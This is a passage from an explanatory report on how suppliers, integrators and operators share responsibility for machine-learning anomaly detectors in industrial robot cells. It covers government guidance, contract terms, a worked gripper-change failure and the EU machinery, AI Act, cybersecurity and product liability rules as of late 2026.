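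An integrator hired for one job may have no contract after the warranty ends, and small firms sometimes close. The operator can pay for support, but should also receive everything another firm would need to repeat the tests. If the operator has neither a support contract nor the staff to refit a model, it shouldn't buy a detector that needs refitting after every change of part.

Dividing the work also creates a risk that each party will take responsibility only for the parts it controls directly, and so overlook harm elsewhere. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) draws this point from Widder and Nafus's interviews with engineers who build AI from modules. A list of tasks prevents this only if it names one party to decide each matter.

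### What nine agencies advised in December 2025

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives government advice on this division. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, wrote it with seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, and the agencies list anomaly detection on local controllers as one use of AI in these systems.

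The agencies address owners and operators, and first ask them to consider whether an established technique would do the job without AI. Owners who go ahead should agree on roles with the AI system's manufacturer, the equipment supplier and any integrator or maintenance contractor. They should test the system away from production before using it there, keep an inventory of AI components, log inputs and outputs, and watch for drift. They should also set limits below which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Staff need enough training to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor or their own senses. The agencies also ask owners to compare the expected false alarms, such as the 864 a day calculated for the example arm, with how often real faults occur.

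From vendors, CISA and ASD's ACSC want owners to demand openness and control:

| What owners should ask of a vendor | What it would mean for the example arm |
|---|---|
| Explicit details of AI features in the contract | The operator learns that the new controller contains a learned detector |
| A list of software components, and where the models run | Staff can check whether a newly found flaw affects the cell |
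| Notice if the vendor finds that the AI can give bad advice | The plant hears about faults missed at other sites |
| A policy on how the vendor uses plant data | Recordings of cell 4 don't train a competitor's model without permission |
| Operation on site without a constant internet connection | The detector keeps working when the connection fails |
| Conditions for switching AI features off, with control left to the operator | Staff can disable a faulty detector and keep the arm running |

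Most of this fits the division of work argued for here, but the agencies give the owner the main role and mention the integrator mainly as a party to consult. That is reasonable for a power company that runs its equipment for decades and employs engineers who know it. A small factory that buys one robot cell has less expertise and less bargaining power with a vendor, so its integrator may have to negotiate for it.

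The agencies advise continuously updating models with new data to reduce errors. On a robot, this could cause the detector to treat a worn gearbox as normal unless there is a frozen reference or a limit on total adaptation.

The document is voluntary advice and creates no legal duties. It is meant for critical infrastructure (essential services such as power and water), but other factories can use it too. It focuses on machine learning and large language models, though the agencies say it may also apply to traditional statistical models, which would include a Mahalanobis distance.

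### From purchase to retirement

The table follows the detector in cell 4. "Decides" means that this party's approval is needed before the work moves on.

| Stage and task | Who supplies information | Who does the work | Who decides | Record that passes on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase: assurance | Supplier (test results, known weaknesses); operator (programs, parts, cost of a miss) | Integrator writes the claim | Operator | Claim for cell 4, program 12 |
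| Purchase: drift and explanation | Supplier (which signals and scores leave the device) | Integrator checks that they are sufficient | Integrator | Signal list |
| Purchase: robustness | Supplier (how it signs updates); operator (who can reach the network) | Integrator writes the threat model | Operator | Threat model |
| Commissioning: assurance | Supplier (reference scores for the compiled version) | Integrator records normal work, sets the threshold and has independent testers stage faults | Integrator, who signs the result | Recordings, test results, threshold |
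| Commissioning: drift | Operator (planned changes of tool and part) | Integrator stores the frozen reference and sets drift limits | Integrator | Reference, and a list of changes that require a retest |
| Commissioning: robustness | Supplier (model file, in confidence) | Security firm | Operator, who accepts or rejects the remaining weaknesses | Test report |
| Commissioning: explanation | Supplier (attribution method); technicians (what they would check) | Integrator writes messages and tries them on staff | Operator | Message templates |
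| Daily use: drift | Technicians (changes of tool, grease and part) | Operator's maintenance engineer reads the summaries | Operator | Drift log |
| Daily use: explanation | Technicians (findings) | Operator's maintenance engineer looks for messages that misled staff | Operator | Completed alarm records |
| Refit or update: assurance, drift and explanation | Supplier (what changed) | Integrator or a successor repeats the tests and revises the limits and messages | Operator | Version, results, name of the approver |
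| Refit or update: robustness | Supplier (newly found weaknesses) | Operator's IT staff install patches; security firm repeats the affected tests | Operator | Patch and test log |
| Retirement: all four tasks | Supplier and integrator (records they must keep) | Operator's staff export the records, cancel keys and erase the model | Operator | Fault history and recordings for the next cell |

The integrator does most of the work before handover, and the operator makes most of the decisions afterwards.

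Retirement is easy to neglect. A scrapped controller may still hold a valid password for the plant network and a copy of the model, which an attacker could study to learn how to fool the same product elsewhere. The recordings are also worth keeping, because a real gearbox failure is better test data for the next detector than most staged ones.

### Handover documents and contract terms

At handover, the operator should receive the assurance case, the recordings, the frozen reference, the threshold with the reasons for it, instructions for repeating every staged fault, and a copy of the last approved model that it can reinstall. CISA (2025) and partner agencies advise owners of operational technology to keep one accurate, up-to-date record of their systems, and the detector's files should be part of it. Night-shift technicians should be able to open these files, as well as the project manager.

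Contracts should settle a few matters that the documents can't:

| Term | Who promises it | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No update takes effect until the operator approves it | Supplier | An overnight update that makes the old threshold useless |
| The last approved version may run for the life of the cell | Supplier | Losing the detector when a subscription ends or the supplier closes |
| Testers may use the model file under a confidentiality agreement | Supplier | Security tests that only guess at how the model works |
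| A fixed price and a deadline for retests after a change of tool | Integrator | Staff skipping the retest because nobody has a budget for it |
| The operator owns the recordings and may give them to another firm | Integrator | Starting again when the integrator leaves |
| Technicians report every change on an agreed list | Operator | The supplier or integrator answering for a cell that no longer matches its tests |

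A large supplier may not give an operator all of these, and the operator should find out which are missing before it buys. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a written agreement with their component suppliers, and the EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, as *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) summarises.

### A gripper change nobody reported

The detector from the grease example compares the second joint's current with a prediction. Suppose it now slows the arm when the current exceeds the prediction by more than 0.7 amperes, and that this threshold gives about one false alarm a week.

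The gripper breaks on a Saturday night. A technician fits a spare that weighs 300 grams less, enters the new weight in the controller and restarts the arm. The arm works perfectly, but the joint now draws 0.3 A less than the detector predicts, so the detector misses faults, just as it did with fresh grease. Nobody notices that the weekly false alarm has stopped.

Five weeks later, a part catches on the edge of the tray for one second, which raises the current by 0.9 A. The gripper change has cut the detector's chance of detecting such a snag from 91% to 25%, and the detector misses this one. The arm keeps pushing and bends both the gripper and the tray. Nobody can prove that the gripper change caused the miss, since the detector would have missed 9% of such snags anyway, but the change made a miss about eight times as likely.

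The supplier's manual required a refit after "major changes" but didn't specify whether 300 grams counted. The integrator had named the old gripper in the assurance case, but had listed the changes that require a retest in an appendix that the maintenance team never received. The operator's change form covered the fence, the speed limit and the protective stop, and the technician had filled it in correctly.

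The drift check worked, and on Monday it reported that the average error had moved to −0.3 A. But the report went to the integrator, whose contract had ended in March, because no one had changed the email address at handover.

Each firm could say that it had done what its contract required. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment, in which split control and poor records let every participant in an AI supply chain blame another. Such changes are also ordinary. Robotics and Automation News (2026), in an article on the US robot safety standard, notes that risks often come from how people use, reconfigure and maintain a robot over time.

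The simplest fix is to have the detector read the payload setting from the controller and compare it with the approved values, which doesn't rely on anyone's memory. If they differ, the screen shows "monitoring not valid for this tool" until somebody approves the change. The technician had entered the right weight, so this warning would have appeared within seconds of the restart. The change form should also have a line for the detector and, following *Physical AI*, record who approved the change, which assumptions they reconsidered and what evidence supports carrying on.

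If the technician had forgotten to enter the new weight, the payload check would have found nothing wrong. Only the drift report would have shown the change, so that report has to go to a named person at the plant, with a deputy to cover holidays.

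## What law and safety standards require

In the gripper example, each firm did what its contract required, but a contract can't remove duties that the law imposes. Those duties depend mainly on what the detector's alarm does and on who sells or changes the machine. In Europe, several of them start to apply between December 2026 and August 2028.

### ISO 10218 for the robot and the cell

A new edition of the robot safety standard ISO 10218 came out in February 2025. Part 1 treats the robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025), because an arm can't do a job without a gripper, a fence or a program. Part 2 covers the finished application and cell. The sources of hazards are often unique to each application, and the risks vary with the integration, programs, use and maintenance, according to the introduction to Part 2 (ISO, 2025). Part 2 also covers misuse that the integrator can reasonably foresee,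 according to the Estonian standards body EVS (2025).

No heading in Part 2 mentions artificial intelligence or machine learning, so the standard applies to a learned detector mainly through what the detector does. If people's safety depends on its alarm stopping the arm, the detector is part of a safety function and must be as reliable as one. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* gives the default for a protective stop as performance level d or safety integrity level 2. Both levels allow less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The example detector with a 1% miss rate would fail about once in 16,800 hours, which is about 60 times that limit. A designer may depart from the default, but only after a more thorough risk assessment with more documentation.

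These levels don't apply to a detector that only sends maintenance messages, but the new edition's cybersecurity requirements may still affect it. Part 2 now has one clause on cybersecurity in the design and another on what the instruction handbook must cover. An integrator who connects a detector to both the controller and the plant network creates a new route from the network to the controller, whatever the detector's purpose.

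ISO standards are voluntary, but some have legal effect in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) put both parts of ISO 10218 on the list of harmonised standards on 7 September 2026. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, authorities presume that the machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). The same decision repeals the list on 20 January 2027, when a new law takes effect and the Commission has to list the standards again under it. Draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) describe a review of about 670 standards for this purpose. The Commission will add restrictions where a standard doesn't cover new requirements, such as those on AI. Following ISO 10218 will therefore probably not be enough to show that a learned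 safety function is lawful.

The United States adopted both parts as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, so the technical requirements are largely the same. The US standard also has a third part for firms that use robots. OSHA can cite the standard as evidence that an employer should have recognised a hazard, but US law has no counterpart to the European presumption of conformity.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

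The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, usually known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It does not define "integrator" and puts most duties on the manufacturer, meaning anyone who makes machinery and either markets it under their own name or puts it into service for their own use.

In the example cell, the arm counts as partly completed machinery because it can't perform a specific application by itself. Its maker supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation. The integrator joins the arm, gripper and conveyor into a working cell and so becomes its manufacturer. The integrator has to assess the risks, compile the technical documentation, declare that the cell conforms and attach the CE marking.

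The integrator must also keep the documentation for at least 10 years. If an authority needs the source code or programming logic in that documentation to check compliance, the integrator must hand it over. An integrator that buys the detector as a sealed program should therefore agree with the supplier in advance how to answer such a request.

Other firms can be the manufacturer instead:

- A plant whose own engineers build the cell for its own use has the manufacturer's duties.
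- A robot maker that sells a complete machine for a specific application, with only the software still to load, has already made machinery and answers for it.
- A software supplier is the manufacturer of a safety component if it sells a detector separately for a safety function, the detector's failure would endanger people, and the machine can run without it. The integrator still answers for the cell as a whole.

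A supplier that sells a detector only for maintenance advice has no manufacturer's duties for it under the Machinery Regulation. The operator's duties come mostly from worker protection law. Directive 2009/104/EC, for example, requires employers to provide suitable work equipment and keep it safe through maintenance.

### When an update makes a new manufacturer

Whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties for the machinery it affects. A physical or digital change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk, and that hazard or risk requires further protection. This protection must be either a guard or protective device that requires changes to the existing safety control system, or a measure to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

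The threshold for a substantial modification is high. The technician who fitted a gripper 300 grams lighter made the detector much worse but probably didn't meet it, because the change didn't require a new guard or a stronger structure. A monthly refit of a maintenance detector doesn't meet it either. The law therefore leaves many changes that affect the detector's accuracy to contracts and change forms.

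The operator might instead install a new model, rely on it to raise the arm's speed, and then need a light curtain wired into the safety controls. If the integrator hadn't planned for these changes, the operator becomes the manufacturer and has to assess and declare conformity itself. This duty covers only the affected machine if a risk assessment shows that the rest of the line is no less safe.

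An integrator can reduce the uncertainty by describing planned refits in the technical documentation, with limits on what they may change. A refit within those limits is then a change the manufacturer foresaw. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who count as manufacturers if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

### Protection against corruption, and records of changes

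"Corruption" in the Machinery Regulation means damage to or manipulation of software, data or signals, whether accidental or deliberate. Connecting another device to the machine must not lead to a hazardous situation. The manufacturer must identify and protect the software and data that are critical for meeting the safety requirements. The machine must show which software it needs to operate safely, and collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration.

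For a detector that triggers a protective stop, the critical files include the model, the scaling values and the threshold. Signing these files and logging rejected updates would cover much of the requirement. A maintenance detector's model isn't critical in this sense, but its connection to the controller still has to be safe. The simplest solution is to let the detector read from the controller but not write to it.

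Control systems also have to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts" by third parties to cause a hazardous situation. A manufacturer can't ignore an attack just because nobody has tried it on a robot yet, but it doesn't have to prepare for every conceivable attack. As AI tools make intrusions easier, more attacks become reasonably foreseeable.

Another requirement limits how detectors can adapt. The manufacturer has to set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A running average that can adapt without limit to a slowly developing fault would probably violate this requirement if it controlled a protective stop. Capping the total adaptation, and testing the cap with slow faults, would make the detector easier to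 justify.

For safety software, the control system has to log interventions and uploaded versions for five years after each upload. Systems with self-evolving behaviour also have to record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. The example arm needs about 500 megabytes of storage a year if a 16-byte message each second is enough, or about 3 terabytes if the record has to include the raw readings behind each decision.

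According to IBF Solutions, EN 50742 sets out the technical details of the requirement to protect against corruption. In April 2026 the European Commission's expert group expected the standard to be published in October. Many firms had asked for these rules to be delayed so that they would start together with the EU's general cybersecurity law, but the Commission did not foresee a delay.

### Is a frozen model "self-evolving"?

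For most machines, including an ordinary robot cell, the manufacturer carries out the conformity assessment itself. The Machinery Regulation makes an exception for safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Their manufacturer has to involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for such assessments. The same applies to machines with such systems built in, but the notified body then assesses only those systems.

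The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A detector that updates its own model while the robot works clearly qualifies if it performs a safety function. But most detectors learn from recordings and then stay fixed until an engineer refits them.

Intertek (2025) argues that fixed models count too. On this broad reading, a model counts if its behaviour was learned and is hard to predict, whenever the learning took place. Intertek's example is a safety monitor whose pre-trained neural network detects anomalies. The company sells testing and AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule that sends more products to outside assessors. But its argument has some merit, because one ground for putting a product on the strict list is uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods, and that uncertainty also affects fixed neural networks.

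The wording better supports the narrow reading. The exception also describes the components as "using machine learning approaches". If every learned model were self-evolving, the words about self-evolving behaviour would be redundant. The Regulation also requires the risk assessment to include hazards that arise later in the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a model that can't change after sale has no such evolution. However, "partially" suggests that lawmakers wanted a wide category, and the text nowhere requires learning to continue after sale.

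Official guidance hadn't settled the question by November 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed four chapters of the Commission's guide on 5 November, including one on corruption and cybersecurity. The editors were still working on AI-supported safety functions, and their draft didn't yet have full approval. The guide won't be legally binding, so a court could decide differently.

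Until this question is settled, an integrator that wants a fixed model to protect people should ask a notified body before building the cell. Keeping the model out of the safety function is cheaper, and engineers usually do so anyway for technical reasons.

A fixed detector may need outside assessment even on the narrow reading. A second list in the Machinery Regulation includes "logic units to ensure safety functions", and a separately sold detector that triggers protective stops might count as one. Manufacturers of listed products may assess conformity themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Without such a standard for learned models, the supplier would need a notified body to assess the detector.

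### What the July 2026 amendment moved

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if product law requires a third-party assessment. Under the original plan, a learned safety function in a robot cell could have had to meet the full requirements of both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation.

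The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, changed this by moving machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. Only a few articles of the AI Act, mainly those on classification and real-world testing, apply directly to high-risk systems in Section B products. The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by the law. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028.

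The delegated acts have to reflect the AI Act's requirements on:

- risk management, data quality and technical documentation
- logs, instructions and human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
- quality management, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents

For a high-risk detector, these would make assurance, drift monitoring and robustness legal duties, and to some extent explanation as well.

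The list leaves out Article 25, which requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers, and Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use such systems. The Commission could still include similar rules, but the amendment doesn't require it to. The law may therefore not make a detector supplier share test results or known weaknesses, so an integrator should require this in the contract.

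Lawmakers made the change mainly to avoid overlap. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, explains in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that a manufacturer should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. It says the aim is to reorganise the obligations, not remove them, but that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. In the meantime, manufacturers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that they meet the AI requirements.

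In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, written for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) criticise the change. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker and leaves no record showing why. They argue that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplicate paperwork, and that machinery now lacks equivalent AI rules until the Commission acts. They add that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create a protection missing from the law.

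The objection about duplicate paperwork is sound, since the amending Regulation lists three articles of the AI Act that let firms combine their risk and quality systems. The claim about a gap needs qualifying, because the high-risk rules for AI in products had not started to apply. The same Regulation postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028 for all such products. Moving machinery therefore removed no protection that workers already had, and if the delegated acts are complete and on time, the postponement will have delayed workers' protection by a year. From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will also require a year of decision records from self-evolving safety systems. Those records would help investigate the forklift accident, at least if the braking system counts as self-evolving.

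The unions' stronger point is that nobody yet knows what the delegated acts will contain. If the Commission is late, the general safety requirements will still apply, but manufacturers will have no specific legal duties on training data or on monitoring the model after sale.

### Three detectors, three classifications

The amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control, but Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion if a failure would endanger health and safety.

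The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) set out a general method for all product sectors in May, before the new wording. The classifications below follow the adopted text, which authorities may interpret differently.

The example detector reports worn gears only so that the plant can plan repairs. If a missed warning leads only to an unplanned stop, Article 6(1a) excludes the detector from the high-risk category. The word "property" causes some doubt, because the detector may also prevent a broken gearbox. But the Machinery Regulation's safety requirements define risk as injury or damage to health. A detector that protects only equipment should therefore not need assessment by a notified body, and it can't be high-risk unless a third-party assessment is required.

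Article 6(1b) makes a detector a safety component if its failure could endanger someone, even if the supplier calls it a maintenance assistant. Suppose the detector also warns of a weak brake in the arm's second joint, and technicians come to treat the absence of a warning as proof that they can safely reach under the raised arm. If the detector misses a failing brake, the arm can sink onto somebody.

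Even if the detector is a safety component under the AI Act, it isn't necessarily high-risk. The Machinery Regulation requires a notified body only for self-evolving systems that ensure a safety function, meaning one that carries out a protective measure. If the integrator's risk assessment relies on a separate brake test and not on the detector's warning, the warning probably isn't a protective measure, and the detector could fall outside the high-risk rules. The integrator would still have to address the hazard, because the risk assessment must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse. The integrator could require a brake test before every entry and have the screen show that "no warning" doesn't mean "safe to enter".

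A detector that stops the arm to protect people performs a safety function under both laws. If it updates itself, a notified body must assess it and it is high-risk. If its model is fixed, the disputed meaning of "self-evolving" determines both whether it needs that assessment and whether the high-risk rules of 2028 will apply.

| Detector | Safety component under the AI Act? | Notified body needed? | High-risk? |
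|---|---|---|---|
| Reports gear wear | No, if a miss endangers nobody | No | No |
| Warns of a weak brake | Yes, if a miss could injure someone | Only if the warning is a protective measure and the model is self-evolving | Only in that case |
| Triggers a protective stop | Yes | Yes if the model updates itself; disputed if it is fixed | Same answer as for the notified body |

A detector that stops the arm only to protect the tray from damage is closer to the first case. However, the integrator should check what happens after a false alarm. If the stopped arm could trap someone's hand under the gripper, a malfunction endangers a person, and Article 6(1b) applies.

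### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It includes maintenance detectors, because it applies whether or not a product has a safety function. Its duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, meaning the firm that markets the product under its own name. The detector's supplier is the manufacturer of the detector, and an integrator that sells a connected cell under its own name is normally the manufacturer of the cell. A plant that builds a cell only for itself has no manufacturer's duties under this Act, because it puts nothing on the market, but it does have them under the Machinery Regulation.

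Under the part of the law that has applied since 11 September 2026, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. This includes products they sold before that date. An integrator can meet such deadlines only if its suppliers and customers know whom to call, including at weekends.

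The main duties start on 11 December 2027. The manufacturer must assess cybersecurity risks, release the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities, check third-party components with due care and list the software components. It must also provide security updates for a support period that reflects the product's expected use, normally at least five years. A robot cell may run much longer, so the operator should ask for the exact end date.

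Under these duties, an operator can still test updates before installing them. If a manufacturer enables automatic security updates by default, it must let users postpone them or opt out. For a tailor-made product, the manufacturer and a business customer may also agree on a different default configuration or on paid updates.

### The new Product Liability Directive

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 governs compensation after harm, not permission to sell, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can order a firm to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

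Only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and it excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The factory with the bent gripper and tray therefore has no claim and has to rely on its contracts. If the arm had injured a technician, the technician could claim against the integrator as manufacturer of the cell. The detector's supplier could also be liable if the detector was defective and caused the injury. The test for a defect is whether the product provides the safety people are entitled to expect, so a missed snag isn't automatically a defect. People can expect little protection from a product sold only for maintenance advice, and much more from one sold as a collision stop.

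A manufacturer that still controls a cell's updates can't avoid liability by showing that the cell was safe on delivery if the defect came from a later update or a missing security update. Someone who substantially modifies the cell outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. The alarm record, version history and change log would be important evidence in such a case.

### Duties now and later

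The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Manufacturer" means the integrator for a typical cell, unless one of the exceptions above applies.

| When | Duty | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| In force until 20 January 2027 | Machinery Directive: risk assessment, declaration and CE marking for a new cell | Manufacturer |
| In force | Safe work equipment and maintenance | Operator, as employer |
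| In force | AI Act, Article 4: measures to support staff's knowledge of AI | The detector's provider, usually its supplier, and the operator |
| In force since 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: reports of exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | Each firm that markets a connected product: supplier, robot maker and integrator |
| Products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules | Manufacturer, maker of a defective component, or whoever substantially modified the product |
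| From 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation, including corruption and control-system rules | Manufacturer, or whoever substantially modifies the machine |
| From 20 January 2027 | Outside assessment of self-evolving safety components | Supplier if it sells the component separately; integrator if the system is built into the cell |
| From 11 December 2027 | Remaining duties of the Cyber Resilience Act | Each firm that markets a connected product |
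| By 2 August 2028 | AI requirements added to the Machinery Regulation | Probably the manufacturer of the machine or safety component; the delegated acts will settle the details |

A cell that reaches the market before 20 January 2027 in line with the old Directive doesn't have to meet the new Regulation unless a firm substantially modifies it after that date. That firm then has to show that the cell complies.
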